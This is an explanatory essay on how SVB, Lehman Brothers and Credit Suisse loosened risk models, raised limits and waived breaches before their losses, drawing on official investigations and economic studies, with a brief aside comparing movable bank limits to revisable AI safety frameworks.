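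When interest rates rise, existing bonds lose value because new ones pay more. SVB had a limit on how much a rise in rates could reduce its equity, meaning what its assets are worth minus what it owes. In April 2022 it was over that limit. It responded by assuming its customers would leave their deposits in the bank longer.

A bank knows when a bond will be repaid, but most business customers can withdraw their deposits at any time, so the bank has to assume how long the money will stay. While it stays, the bank has cheap funding. If market rates rise to 3% and customers still accept almost no interest, their deposits become more valuable to the bank, and the gain grows with every year the bank assumes they will stay. In the calculation, this gain offsets the loss on the bonds.

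A hypothetical bank has $100 billion of bonds, $90 billion of deposits and $10 billion of equity. As a rough rule, when interest rates rise, a bond or deposit loses a percentage of its value equal to the rise in percentage points multiplied by the average number of years until the money is repaid. The bonds have an average of five years left, so a rise of two percentage points reduces their value by 10%.

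| Assumed average stay of deposits | Loss on bonds | Gain on deposits | Fall in equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $10 billion | $3.6 billion | $6.4 billion (64%) |
| 4 years | $10 billion | $7.2 billion | $2.8 billion (28%) |

If the limit is a fall of 30%, the bank can end a serious breach by changing "2 years" to "4 years" in its model. The bank still holds the same bonds, and its customers can still withdraw their money the next morning.

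Such an assumption can be reasonable. Many households leave money in a current account for years whatever happens to interest rates, and a bank that treated all its deposits as if they might be withdrawn tomorrow would also misjudge its risk. SVB had much weaker grounds for it. Its deposits rose from $103.2 billion in 2020 to $191.4 billion in 2021, so at least 46% of them had arrived within about a year, and the bank had little experience of how long they would stay. By the end of 2022, more than 94% of its deposits were uninsured, which gave customers a strong reason to withdraw them at the first sign of trouble.

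Rising rates were also likely to make deposits leave sooner. They gave customers a reason to move cash to something that paid more, and they made investors less willing to fund start-ups, which then had to spend their deposits. So SVB was assuming that deposits would stay for a long time in a scenario that would encourage customers to withdraw them. The Federal Reserve OIG thought that both management and supervisors had presumed loyalty would keep depositors at the bank.

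The Federal Reserve concluded in its review of the failure that SVB had changed its assumptions "to reduce how these risks were measured rather than fully addressing" them. The bank did this with its interest-rate risk and, after failing its internal stress tests, with its liquidity risk, the danger of running short of cash. It also removed hedges that would have gained value as rates rose, because management was focused on short-term profit and on protection against falling rates.

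Interest rates rose from 0.25% in March 2022 to 4.5% in December. On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise $2 billion in new capital. The next day customers asked to withdraw about $42 billion, a quarter of all deposits, and requests for another $100 billion followed on 10 March. Regulators closed the bank that day. By May they estimated the cost to the US deposit insurance fund at $16.1 billion.

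With lower readings, JPMorgan's CIO traders kept adding to a position, while SVB, which had already bought most of its bonds by April 2022, used its new assumption to avoid selling or hedging them. Selling or hedging would have been expensive, but the decision to do neither looks especially costly because the bank still had time to act after the breach. Rates had only just begun to rise, and most of the losses on the bonds were still to come.

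Credit Suisse also changed a measure under pressure. It switched to a milder stress scenario for its client Archegos before Archegos collapsed.

### Evidence from banks that did not fail

Cases like these become public because the losses were enormous. If a bank adopts a model that understates its risk and nothing goes wrong, there is no Senate investigation to make its emails public. To find out how common the practice is, economists have compared the risks that many banks report with what happened later, or with what other banks reported about the same loans.

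They look mainly at the figures banks give their regulators. The arithmetic is the same as for an internal limit, with the bank's capital in place of L. If regulators require m dollars of capital for each dollar of assets, a bank can support assets worth its capital divided by m. After a loss, it has less capital and must sell assets, raise money from shareholders or reduce m. Banks short of capital therefore have the most to gain from reporting less risk.

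Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk*, tested this on trading portfolios, using overshoots as evidence. A bank that chooses a model that gives a low VaR has to expect more overshoots. The researchers found that banks had substantially more overshoots in the quarter after their equity capital fell. The effect was especially large at banks with big trading operations and when risk was high across the financial system.

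The last of those findings has an innocent explanation. In a crisis, banks lose capital as markets become more volatile, and losses will overshoot a VaR based on calmer months even if banks report honestly. To separate this from deliberate under-reporting, Begley and colleagues used a feature of the Basel capital rules: the benefit of under-reporting changes abruptly at a certain point. There is no reason to expect market volatility to change at the same point. The pattern they found there supports the view that banks were trying to save capital.

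The rules of the time included a modest penalty for overshoots. A bank had to hold capital of at least three times its VaR, and the multiple rose with the number of overshoots to a maximum of four. Suppose a bank's true VaR was $100 million, so an honest report required $300 million of capital. If it reported $70 million, it needed $210 million, or $280 million with the maximum penalty. Understating VaR by more than a quarter reduced the capital a bank needed, even after the full penalty. Supervisors could also deter understatement by ordering a bank to fix its model.

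Banks estimate the risks of their loans, such as the chance that a borrower will default. These estimates are usually hard to compare across banks, because a bank that reports low risk may simply have safer customers. *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) avoids this problem by comparing estimates for syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly to one borrower. Each bank reports its own estimate of the same risk, and the banks with less capital reported lower estimates.

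The result held after the researchers allowed for lasting differences between banks, such as a tendency to use optimistic models for reasons unrelated to capital. The relationship was also stronger for loans that were large, risky or hard for outsiders to assess, where a low estimate saves more capital or is harder to challenge.

To test whether the banks with less capital knew something reassuring about the borrower, Plosser and Santos compared the banks' risk estimates with loan prices, since lenders should charge more for loans they consider riskier. The estimates from banks with less capital explained prices less well than those from better-capitalised banks, which suggests that they contained less information about the borrowers.

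## Raising the limit or leaving positions outside it

JPMorgan and SVB changed how they measured positions they already held. Lehman Brothers used more direct methods between 2006 and 2008. It left its fastest-growing investments out of its stress tests, stopped enforcing a limit on the size of single deals and raised its firm-wide limit three times. After Lehman went bankrupt in September 2008, the lawyer Anton Valukas investigated the failure as the bankruptcy court's examiner. *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (2010) reconstructs these decisions from internal emails and interviews.

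Lehman had mostly bought mortgages and property loans to sell them on. In 2006 its management decided to keep more investments. The firm expanded in commercial property, private equity (stakes in companies that are not traded on an exchange) and leveraged loans, which go to companies with heavy debts, often to pay for a takeover. These investments could be very profitable, but they were hard to sell in a bad market. A strategy presentation that March included a target of 15% annual growth for both the firm's balance sheet and its risk appetite, which meant Lehman planned to raise its main risk limit along with the business the limit was supposed to restrain.

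### What the stress tests left out

Each month Lehman calculated what it would lose in 13 or 14 scenarios, such as a repeat of the 1987 stock market crash. When it began these tests in about 2005, it included only assets it could easily trade, such as shares and bonds. That was defensible at the time because its property and private equity holdings were small, and it is hard to apply a sudden price shock to an asset that is rarely sold.

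Lehman did not revise the tests when its strategy changed. In February 2007 a draft internal audit advised the firm to address its main risks, including illiquidity and concentration, but Lehman took no significant steps to add the missing investments until 2008. Until late 2007 the tests also omitted leveraged loans that Lehman had promised but not yet made, apparently by accident.

In 2008 risk staff ran two experimental tests that included the missing assets.

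| Experimental test | Loss on assets in the regular tests | Loss on assets previously left out | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $2.0 billion | $7.4 billion | $9.4 billion |
| Second | $2.5 billion | $10.9 billion | $13.4 billion |

The regular tests had covered only about a fifth of the potential losses. Senior management never saw these results, and by then Lehman owned the assets.

An earlier episode suggests that such figures could have made a difference. In May 2007 Roger Nagioff became head of the fixed income division, replacing a manager whom Lehman had removed partly for not growing the business aggressively enough. Nagioff had a stress loss calculated for the leveraged loans alone, which came to $3.2 billion, and showed it to Richard Fuld, the chief executive, on 31 May. Fuld was surprised and concerned, and within a month Nagioff had permission to cut the firm's loan commitments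 from $36 billion to $20 billion. But many deals were already under negotiation, and Lehman took on another $25.4 billion of commitments before it slowed in August.

### The limit on single deals

By 2007, Lehman's limit on what it could lose on a single deal was $250 million, and a related limit capped the size of a leveraged loan. The firm told outsiders that its Executive Committee would waive these limits only in "rare circumstances".

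In late 2006 Lehman's management decided to stop enforcing the limits, which depended partly on the firm's equity. Lehman had less equity than its competitors, so it had been turning down deals they could accept, or taking smaller shares of them. Alex Kirk, who ran the loan business, and Madelyn Antoncic, the chief risk officer, both wanted to keep the limits, but Fuld and two other senior executives overruled them.

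By July 2007 Lehman had committed to about 30 deals that exceeded the loss cap, some by a factor of six. On 24 of the largest, it had promised roughly $10 billion more than the limits allowed. That month its staff proposed raising the cap to $400 million and leaving the risk of default out of the calculation, which would halve each deal's measured loss. Together, the changes would have allowed a deal with a loss of $800 million under the old method, 3.2 times the existing cap. Only nine of the existing deals would have remained over the limit.

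Also in July, Lehman's managers began to worry that the firm could not fund everything it had promised. One of them, Ian Lowitt, wrote to a colleague that markets "do seize up" and that "this is why one has concentration limits".

### Three increases in the firm-wide limit

Lehman's firm-wide risk appetite limit was supposed to be its strictest. Every day, the bank compared this limit with its "usage", the measured risk of its positions.

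| Date | Limit | Measured usage |
|---|---|---|
| November 2006 | $2.3 billion | $2.12 billion (monthly average) |
| March to May 2007 | $3.3 billion | $2.6 billion (quarterly average) |
| August 2007 | $3.3 billion | $3.27 billion (monthly average) |
| 11 September 2007 | $3.5 billion | About $3.6 billion |
| 15 October 2007 | $3.5 billion | $4.27 billion |
| From 3 December 2007 | $4.0 billion | Within the limit |

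Antoncic had argued for a 2007 limit of $2.6 billion or $2.7 billion. The $3.3 billion limit was a compromise with other senior managers, and Lehman changed how it calculated the limit to justify that figure. In late August 2007 Antoncic wanted to reconsider a further increase because revenue was likely to slow, but Lehman raised the limit to $3.5 billion on 7 September.

Lehman approved the last increase on 14 January 2008 and backdated it to 3 December, which removed every firm-wide breach from that date on. If Lehman had kept its 2007 assumptions, the new limit would have been about $2.5 billion, and it would have had to cut its measured risk by 41% from the mid-October level to meet it. The $4 billion limit it adopted required a cut of only 6%. JPMorgan's increases in 2012, by contrast, were meant to be temporary.

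The formula made such an increase easy to justify. The limit was expected revenue minus certain deductions, so a more ambitious revenue plan raised the limit and allowed Lehman to take the risks the plan required. For 2008 Lehman assumed revenue of $21 billion, 9% more than in 2007, while outside analysts were forecasting about $19.2 billion. If the deductions stayed the same, the extra $1.8 billion would raise the limit by the same amount, though some deductions, such as pay, might rise with revenue and reduce the effect.

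Lehman had some grounds for leniency. Rising volatility increased its usage of the limit even on positions it had held for months, and selling would have meant accepting losses. On 2 October its risk committee temporarily approved the breach because of "unusual circumstances in the marketplace". But part of the increase came from new deals, and part came from investments that Lehman had expected to sell and couldn't, and being stuck with those did increase its risk.

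The breaches did little to shrink Lehman's positions. Managers halted new leveraged loans and property deals in early August 2007 because they expected to run short of long-term funding, by as much as $14.5 billion at the end of October, and raising a risk limit could not fix that. Lehman's net assets then grew from $373 billion in November 2007 to $397 billion in February 2008. The firm gave its businesses firm-wide targets for reducing them only after 20 March, when the near-collapse of Bear Stearns, another investment bank, had alarmed the markets.

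### Archstone

These decisions worked together in Lehman's largest investment. In May 2007 Lehman and Tishman Speyer, a property company, agreed to buy Archstone, which owned more than 88,000 apartments, for about $22 billion. Lehman promised to lend up to $8.5 billion, invest $250 million permanently and buy about $2.3 billion of "bridge equity", an ownership stake it meant to resell within months.

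Risk managers told Valukas that they had little say in the decision. On 7 May Jeffrey Goodman, the risk manager for property, wrote to Antoncic that the chief financial officer had "significant concerns" about the size of the property business and how much of the firm's equity was tied up in such deals. Before committing to the deal, Lehman does not appear to have systematically calculated how Archstone would affect its risk appetite usage, or to have stress-tested its property investments. Staff did know, however, that such a large deal would put the firm over its limit.

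Senior managers considered the Archstone deal repeatedly in two committees and made its sponsor find a partner. Bank of America agreed to take half of the bridge equity and some of the debt, so the committees' review worked as a control by reducing Lehman's risk. The property group's limit did not reduce the risk, because management had decided not to enforce it. The deal raised the group's usage from $689 million to $1,233 million, against a limit of $720 million.

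Lehman normally added a deal to its usage as soon as it made the commitment, but it left out Archstone's bridge equity until 13 August, almost three months after committing to it. Risk staff said their first calculations had given unstable results that they considered unreasonable. That may be true, but for those months Lehman counted the bridge equity as if it carried no risk. Antoncic recalled that she "hit the roof" when she learned of the omission. The corrected figures showed that Lehman had been over the firm-wide limit almost continuously since the commitment.

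In September, Lehman announced that its chief financial officer would replace Antoncic as chief risk officer. Valukas found no evidence that the change was connected to the breaches. By the time the purchase closed on 5 October, Lehman and its partners had sold only $71 million of the deal's $4.6 billion of bridge equity. Lehman later wrote down its investment by hundreds of millions of dollars.

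### What the board heard

Lehman's directors knew about the strategy and supported it. In January 2007 management told them about the increase to $3.3 billion, and they agreed that the firm needed to take more risk to compete. They learned much less about what happened next.

On 11 September 2007 management told the board's Finance and Risk Committee that usage was within the limit. Average usage in August had been, but that day the firm was $97 million over the limit it had raised four days earlier. The board first heard of a breach on 15 October, more than four months after it began. The chief financial officer, Christopher O'Meara, said that usage had averaged $3.7 billion in September, $200 million over the limit, but did not say that it was $769 million over on the day of the meeting. He had also removed the limit from the chart that directors usually received, because he preferred to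 explain the breach in person and did not want them to think Lehman was "out of bounds".

In January 2008 the committee's papers did mention that the stress tests excluded property and private equity, but none of the directors Valukas asked remembered noticing this. Management also presented the new $4 billion limit and warned that the revenue forecast behind it was "very aggressive", but directors generally did not recall any discussion of the changes to the calculation.

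### Why the examiner found no breach of duty

Valukas looked for "colorable" claims, meaning those with enough credible evidence for a court to uphold them. He found none against Lehman's officers or directors over these risk decisions.

His main reason was the business judgment rule in Delaware, where Lehman was incorporated. Courts there presume that a company's leaders were informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company's best interests. To win, a claimant must overcome that presumption and then prove gross negligence, which means recklessness or conduct beyond the bounds of reason. The rule protects leaders of financial firms especially strongly, because choosing which risks to take is those firms' business.

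Lehman set its own limits, and no law required it to obey them. Valukas called them "merely tools" to help managers decide. The managers had discussed Archstone for weeks and expected it to make money. They had also avoided some of the investments that ruined other banks. A case against them would depend heavily on the testimony of risk managers, who are naturally more cautious than the people running the business.

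The weakest part of this defence is the claim that the decisions were informed. Managers knew the basic facts of each deal, which was legally sufficient. But without proper stress tests, they did not know how large the combined losses might be.

A month after publishing the report, Valukas (2010), in *Public Policy Issues Raised by the Report of the Lehman Bankruptcy Examiner*, told Congress that management had adjusted the limits to suit its business goals and that they had become "meaningless". This is compatible with the legal conclusion, since managers can honestly exercise their judgment while making a limit useless to everyone else.

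### What a movable limit still tells people

A limit can be useful to the managers who set it even if they are free to change it, because a breach shows that they are taking more risk than they planned. Lehman's daily figures did show this, and its managers could have concluded either that the plan was too cautious or that the firm had taken too much risk. But the comparison works only if the method of calculating risk stays the same. Lehman changed the calculation along with the limit, which made it harder even for its own managers to see how far they had moved from the original plan.

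Staff lower down who cannot change a limit should know from it when to stop. At Lehman they received conflicting instructions. In June 2007 Goodman reported that a senior manager in the property group felt "trapped" between limits the group had already exceeded and bosses who wanted more growth. In April of that year, another manager had asked whether the firm had any limit on lending for takeovers.

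Directors, regulators and lenders lose the most, because they use the limit to judge risks they can't see. If managers raise it whenever usage reaches it, a report that the firm is "within its limit" will be true whether the firm stands to lose $2 billion or $8 billion. Directors, regulators and lenders also need to know the usage itself, what it leaves out, and when and why the limit changed. For example, usage in mid-October 2007 was 22% above the limit then in force but 86% above the limit of a year earlier. People who rely on AI developers' safety frameworks need a similar history, since developers can revise those too.

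Lehman had encouraged outsiders to rely on its limit. It told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), its main regulator, in writing that the limit was a "binding constraint" that "could not be exceeded under any circumstances". But most of the Lehman staff Valukas interviewed said senior management could cure a breach by granting a reprieve or raising the limit.

Better information might not have changed the outcome. The SEC learned in October 2007 that Lehman was more than 20% over its limit, and asked only whether staff had escalated the breach properly. It told Valukas that it did not second-guess business decisions when staff had done so. Several directors said that if they had known the size and duration of the breaches, they would have wanted to discuss them with management, but none said that knowing would have changed their views.

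## How a risk committee comes to accept exceptions

Lehman's top managers changed its limits in a handful of large decisions. At Credit Suisse, a Swiss bank, business managers and risk staff made many smaller exceptions for a single client, Archegos Capital Management, most of them for a plausible reason. Archegos invested the personal fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager. When it defaulted in March 2021, the bank lost about $5.5 billion. A committee of the bank's directors hired the law firm Paul, Weiss to investigate the loss. Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021) traces the exceptions through emails, minutes and interviews with staff.

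### How a fixed margin shrinks

Archegos came to place most of its bets with Credit Suisse through swaps. In such a swap, the bank pays the client the gain if the price of the shares rises, and the client pays the bank the loss if it falls, but the client doesn't own the shares. The bank usually buys them itself, so that its gains and losses on them offset what it pays or receives on the swap. If the client stops paying while the price is falling, the bank has to cover its loss from the margin, the collateral that the client posted for this purpose.

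Suppose a client takes out a swap on $100 of shares and posts $7.50 of margin. The shares rise to $150 and the bank pays the client the $50 gain. If the margin is fixed, the bank still holds $7.50, which is now 5% of the position. The table shows what the bank loses if the shares then fall by 20% and the client doesn't pay.

| Value of the shares | Margin rule | Margin held | Loss on the shares | Loss after using the margin |
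|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | Fixed at $7.50 | $7.50 | $20 | $12.50 |
| $150 | Fixed at $7.50 | $7.50 | $30 | $22.50 |
| $150 | Kept at 7.5% | $11.25 | $30 | $18.75 |
| $150 | Kept at 20% | $30 | $30 | None |

Dynamic margining keeps a client's margin in line with its position. It also lets a bank require more margin when the client's positions are hard to sell or concentrated in a few shares. Credit Suisse used dynamic margining for shares that Archegos bought with money borrowed from the bank, but its swaps with Archegos had fixed margins and typically ran for two years. As the swap positions gained value, the margin therefore protected the bank less, and there were no missed payments to alert anyone to the problem.

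### Exceptions before the breaches

Credit Suisse had been lenient with Hwang for years. In 2012 his previous fund, Tiger Asia, pleaded guilty to wire fraud and settled US insider trading claims. Hwang returned outside investors' money and renamed the firm Archegos. In 2014 a Hong Kong tribunal banned him and the firm from trading there for four years.

The bank's policy required the business to start a review when a client might damage the bank's reputation. The employee who covered Archegos started one only in 2015, after colleagues had chased him for months and warned that they might close the account. His submission described the insider trading as an "isolated, one-time event" and included three pages from Archegos about its own improvements. The reviewers approved the client without conditions. Those in London raised no objection because they believed a UK subsidiary was not Archegos's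 main trading entity, although the bank was booking Archegos's swaps there.

When the Hong Kong ban ended in 2018, the business asked to resume trading there and attached the same compliance documents. The bank's financial crime staff decided to suspend the client, but they reversed the decision within a week after the business objected, although one London reviewer had pointed out that the offender was the head of the firm and still running it, rather than a junior employee it had since dismissed.

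The bank began making exceptions to the margin rules in 2017. The portfolio Archegos had bought with borrowed money consisted mostly of long positions, which gain when prices rise, and this triggered an extra margin charge of 10%. Archegos asked the bank to drop the charge because its swaps were mostly short positions, which gain when prices fall. The bank agreed, provided that neither long nor short positions exceeded 75% of the combined portfolio. By November the long share was 77%, and it later reached 82%. The bank waived the breach and waited, which seemed to have worked when Archegos was back below 75% by June 2018.

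In 2019 Archegos asked Credit Suisse for lower margins on its swaps, saying that another bank charged it less. Credit Suisse cut the standard rate from an average of about 20% to 7.5%. Staff had tested the change on Archegos's portfolio at the time, in which long and short positions offset each other, and found that the total margin would be almost three times the bank's exposure in a severe crash. Archegos also agreed to post more margin on any position larger than two days' normal trading in the share, and a few months later the bank gained the right to raise margins at its discretion.

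The case for the cut depended on these conditions, but nobody set up a way to track the size of the positions. Many later passed the threshold, but the bank never charged the extra margin. The offset also disappeared. By late February 2020, long positions made up 69% of the portfolio, and by May even the swaps were slightly long. The margin stayed at 7.5%, and Archegos put more of its business where the margin was lowest. By September 2020, swaps made up 74% of its positions at the bank, and the average margin on them had fallen to 5.9%, compared with 15% on the shares it bought with borrowed money.

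### The breaches of 2020

Two teams monitored the bank's exposure to Archegos. The business's own risk team, in the first line of defence, set margins and dealt with the client. The credit risk department, in the second line, set limits on how much the bank could lose. In February 2020 the head of the business's risk team died in an accident. The manager who took over had covered Archegos in sales for several years and had never worked in risk.

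The credit risk department used two main measures. Potential exposure was an estimate of the most the bank could lose if Archegos defaulted, leaving out the worst 5% of outcomes. Stress exposure was the loss in a specified market crash after subtracting Archegos's margin.

| Date | Measure | Reading | Limit | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 April 2020 | Potential exposure | $203 million | $20 million | The business said it was comfortable with the margins |
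| 22 July 2020 | Stress exposure, severe share crash | $828 million | $250 million | The business's risk team proposed new margin rules but never applied them |
| 24 August 2020 | Potential exposure | $528 million | $20 million | Credit risk staff asked for higher margins on new long positions |
| 25 September 2020 | Stress exposure, several shocks at once | $799 million | $400 million | A senior risk officer raised the limit to $900 million |
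| Early January 2021 | Potential exposure | $46 million | $20 million | Credit risk staff proposed a limit of $50 million |
| Early February 2021 | Stress exposure, severe share crash | About $1.4 billion | $500 million | The bank obtained $500 million of extra margin |

In late August 2020 the head of the business's risk team suggested a milder test scenario, "Bad Week", in which shares fall by 20% in developed markets and 30% in emerging ones. The bank had been using "Severe Equity Crash", with falls of 30% and 45%. He argued that Archegos's shares were in large companies and easy to sell, and that the bank could end the swaps on any day.

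The switch had a large effect because the bank subtracted margin from the loss. On $100 of American shares with $6 of margin, the exposure is $24 under the severe scenario and $14 under the milder one, a reduction of 42%. Credit risk staff agreed to the change, but even after it Archegos was at nearly twice its limit. The *Final Notice* (2023) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the UK supervisor that fined two of the bank's subsidiaries, describes using the milder scenario for a hedge fund as rare. The bank normally applied it as a supplementary test for clients with very liquid portfolios, often with dynamic margins. Archegos had fixed margins, and its holdings were too large to sell quickly even though the shares traded heavily.

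On 3 September, the credit risk analyst who covered Archegos wrote to his supervisor that everyone he trusted to "have a backbone" in the business's risk team had left. The supervisor agreed that the team was doing too little. When they pressed the team again, it said it was making progress.

There was some progress. Traders refused to add to certain positions at the existing margins, and Archegos moved $500 million of hard-to-sell shares away from the bank. But on 9 September the business renewed $78 million of long swaps for another two years at a 7.5% margin.

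Archegos may also have stood out less than we would expect from its numbers. In October 2020 the bank's internal auditors counted 1,004 open breaches of credit limits in the trading businesses they examined. Market movements had caused 824 of them, which had been open for an average of 100 days. Staff who dealt with so many unresolved breaches had less reason to treat another one as an emergency.

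### The committee's first meeting

Credit Suisse had recently lost $214 million after ignoring such warnings about another client, the hedge fund Malachite Capital Management, which defaulted in March 2020. Malachite had brought in less than $7 million of revenue since 2014. The same analyst covered both Malachite and Archegos. Internal auditors found that staff had paid too little attention to breaches of limits, that fixed margins had been too low and that the bank had not used its right to demand more margin.

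In response, the bank created the Counterparty Oversight Committee to review clients whose risks were large compared with the revenue they produced. The investment bank's chief risk officer and chief operating officer co-chaired it, and the members included the heads of its main businesses. The credit risk department put Archegos on the agenda for the first meeting, on 29 September 2020, which brought the problem to people with the authority to act on it.

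Members had one page about Archegos. It listed a potential exposure of $395 million at the end of August, a stress exposure of $921 million and revenue of $9.7 million so far that year. Credit risk staff and the head of the business's risk team presented the case. The credit risk staff said that Archegos used five or six times leverage, compared with two or three times at similar funds, and that it could gain or lose 25% in a month. They also said it had never missed a margin call, even during that spring's market turbulence.

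The head of the business's risk team then listed four measures on which the two teams had already agreed:

- Archegos would post higher margins on new trades, which left the old swaps as they were.
- It had moved $500 million of illiquid shares elsewhere. This did reduce the bank's exposure, though the shares came from the portfolio with the higher margins.
- The bank would discuss an extra charge for one-sided portfolios with the client. It never introduced one.
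- The bank would move the swaps to a subsidiary that accepted larger exposures, which would leave the positions unchanged.

According to the minutes, the committee decided that credit risk staff should "notify of any changes with the counterparty" and that it would return to Archegos "at a future meeting". It set no date for ending the breaches, introducing dynamic margins or reporting back.

The way the teams presented the case helps explain the missing deadline. Members heard that the business and the risk department had agreed on a remedy, so they had no dispute to settle. They also tended to leave each client to the colleagues whose business served it. Some members described the discussions to the investigators as "collegial", and one said the committee had no "teeth". Its written terms provided for escalation to the investment bank's chief executive only when members could not agree,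 so the escalation ended when they agreed to a weak plan.

According to the minutes, credit risk staff were also to compare the margin Archegos had posted with what the bank's standard rules would require. The comparison might have changed the discussion, but nobody presented it, and none of the staff involved later remembered the request. The committee did not discuss Archegos again for more than five months.

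### A larger appetite and higher limits

Three days after the meeting, the credit risk department itself asked for an exception. Archegos's swaps were held in a UK subsidiary that limited stress exposure to $400 million for a client with Archegos's credit rating. Archegos's stress exposure was $799 million, and the department asked for a temporary limit of $900 million. One of the reassurances it gave was that the new committee had discussed Archegos that week.

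The subsidiary's rules allowed such a "bespoke appetite" if there was a plan to reduce the exposure or a compelling business reason with suitable safeguards. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that the $900 million approved for Archegos, which was rated BB-, was only $100 million below the limit for AAA-rated clearing houses and important governments. Risk staff in London had noted drawbacks, but nobody passed them on to the senior officer who approved the request and co-chaired the committee. In late November the department asked for another month because the exposure had not materially changed, and he approved that as well.

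In December the bank moved Archegos to a second UK subsidiary, where the standard limit was $800 million. The bank was closing the first subsidiary anyway, but staff had also presented the move as a way to fix the breach. Archegos exceeded the new limit immediately. In the rush to finish before the end of the year, the bank gave up several contractual protections. One was the right to demand more margin on the same day, which had helped persuade credit risk staff to accept the 2019 cut. The bank now had to give three days' notice.

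The department then lowered Archegos's rating to B+ in the annual credit review because its results were volatile, its portfolio was concentrated and its borrowing had increased. The guideline capped potential exposure to a fund with that rating at $10 million, but the review recommended a limit of $50 million, slightly above the fund's current potential exposure of $46 million. It also doubled the limit on stress exposure from $250 million to $500 million without giving a separate reason. Potential exposure had reached $213 million by 21 January, before the investment bank's chief risk officer had approved the new limit.

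### The meeting of 8 March 2021

Credit risk staff pushed harder in February, after specialists confirmed that the high readings were valid. The director responsible for hedge funds wanted to return to the severe crash scenario and thought Archegos needed to post about $1 billion more. He also asked why the bank had rights to end the swaps and raise margins if it would not use them without the client's consent. The head of the business's risk team replied that requesting $1 billion was "pretty much asking them to move their business".

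The business asked Archegos for $750 million and got $500 million, most of which Archegos already had at the bank and could have withdrawn at any time. Turning it into fixed margin did improve the bank's protection, because Archegos could no longer withdraw it on request.

Software engineers at Credit Suisse calculated that Archegos would owe about $4 billion in margin if its swaps followed the same dynamic rules as its other portfolio, $3 billion more than it had posted. The head of the business's risk team then asked an analyst to draft easier terms, with margins of around 15%. He said later that he had wanted to match what other banks charged. The analyst's version would have required Archegos to post about $1.27 billion more. Credit Suisse's investigators found no evidence that anyone told the credit risk department about the $3 billion. The bank sent the easier terms to Archegos on 24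 February and got no response.

On 8 March the committee had 90 minutes to discuss six clients. Members learned that Archegos's positions at the bank had grown to about $21 billion, while the next-largest swap client had $5 billion. Selling some of its largest holdings would take up all of the market's trading in those shares for three to seven days. The margins were only 8% or 9%.

The committee decided to move Archegos to dynamic margins "within the next couple of weeks". If there was no progress by the middle of the following week, the bank would ask for another $250 million. The head of the business's risk team was responsible for carrying this out by April.

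None of the committee members could later say how they had arrived at $250 million, though some recalled that the head of equities had suggested it. They knew that Archegos had received a proposal, but apparently nobody told them that it required $1.27 billion, and nobody asked. The figures in their own papers also implied a larger sum than $250 million. In January the stress exposure had been $1.46 billion, which was $960 million over the new limit. The $500 million posted in February would have reduced that excess to $460 million if the positions had not grown.

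Members also did not hear that Archegos probably held the same shares through other banks, though an analyst in each risk team had warned his superiors about this in February. If several banks demanded more margin at once, Archegos might have to sell, and the banks would all be trying to sell the same shares.

### Seven approvals

On 16 February the two risk teams told payments staff not to return any money to Archegos without their approval. The teams then approved all seven requests Archegos made between 11 and 19 March, so this apparently strong control did not stop the bank from paying out $2.4 billion.

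The money was Archegos's accumulated gains, and the teams reasoned that the bank had no legal right to keep it. They also noted that at least $500 million would remain. But the contract let the bank demand more margin on three days' notice, and the investigators found no sign that anyone considered it. On 11 March an analyst calculated that the proposed terms would now require $1.49 billion, which Archegos could have covered with about 60% of the money it had at the bank.

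Archegos cancelled three calls about the proposal, the committee's deadline passed, and the bank never collected the $250 million. The bank did apply higher margins to new trades, charging an average of 21.2% on the $1.48 billion of net long positions that Archegos added in its last two weeks. The payment control, however, fits the definition of compliance theatre, because staff performed it seven times without affecting the payments.

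On 22 March the share price of the media company ViacomCBS, Archegos's largest holding, began to fall sharply. Two days later Archegos told Credit Suisse that it could not meet the next day's margin calls. The investment bank's chief executive and the group's chief risk officer both recalled first hearing of Archegos that evening. Credit Suisse ended the swaps on 26 March and began selling.

By then, an extra $1.27 billion in margin would have covered less than a quarter of the $5.5 billion loss, and $3 billion a little over half, if everything else had stayed the same. A large margin demand might also have forced Archegos to sell earlier. Reducing the risk would have been much easier in September 2020, when Archegos's positions at the bank were worth $9.5 billion.

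### Risks in plain sight

The investigators found no fraud or ill intent among the bank's staff. They also concluded that the bank had risk controls and that its systems had identified the danger. The case differs from Kerviel's because the people responding to these alarms already knew about the positions.

Archegos probably misled Credit Suisse about its wider position. Investment International reported that police later arrested Hwang and the firm's former finance chief on charges of racketeering and securities fraud. Such deception may explain why credit risk staff were reassured in February 2021 when Archegos told them it had $6.6 billion in cash and spare margin. It does not explain the bank's response to the breaches, since the bank could see the size, concentration and margins of its own swaps.

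The finding that controls were not lacking is slightly too generous. The bank had no set timetable for ending a breach, which its auditors blamed for some of the delays. The bank also did not fund a $150,000 software change that would have let it recalculate the margin on long-running swaps, although Archegos would have had to agree to the new terms.

The directors who commissioned the inquiry also had an interest in who was blamed. A Risk.net article, *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse’s Archegos mess*, objected that the investigators had not mentioned a US rule requiring the board or chief executive of a swap-dealing unit to review quarterly risk reports. The investigators found that junior staff had raised concerns and that senior managers had failed to act. The US Federal Reserve emphasised this more, referring in its order to "repeated escalation of red flags by staff to multiple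 levels of management" (quoted in Investment Executive's *UBS sanctioned for Credit Suisse’s Archegos failures*).

### How staff justified the exceptions

Staff used the same few arguments to justify exceptions that looked different on paper. The business usually proposed the remedy, and the credit risk department decided whether to accept it. The business preferred measures that the client would tolerate. One was to have Archegos add short positions in market indices, which also gave the bank more business.

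These hedges worked well in the bank's stress tests, where all shares in a market fell by the same percentage. If a client has $100 of ViacomCBS shares and a $100 short position in an index, a 30% fall across the market costs it nothing overall. If only ViacomCBS falls by 30%, the client loses $30. Archegos's main danger was a fall in the share prices of a few companies, so the hedges reduced the losses shown in the stress tests much more than they reduced the actual risk.

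Archegos had always paid its margin calls and often cooperated when the bank asked for changes, and staff also treated this as evidence that it was safe. But a client whose shares are rising mostly receives money, and a heavily indebted client can pay every call until its cash runs out. On 24 March 2021 Archegos paid Credit Suisse $177 million in full, and that evening it said it could not pay the next call.

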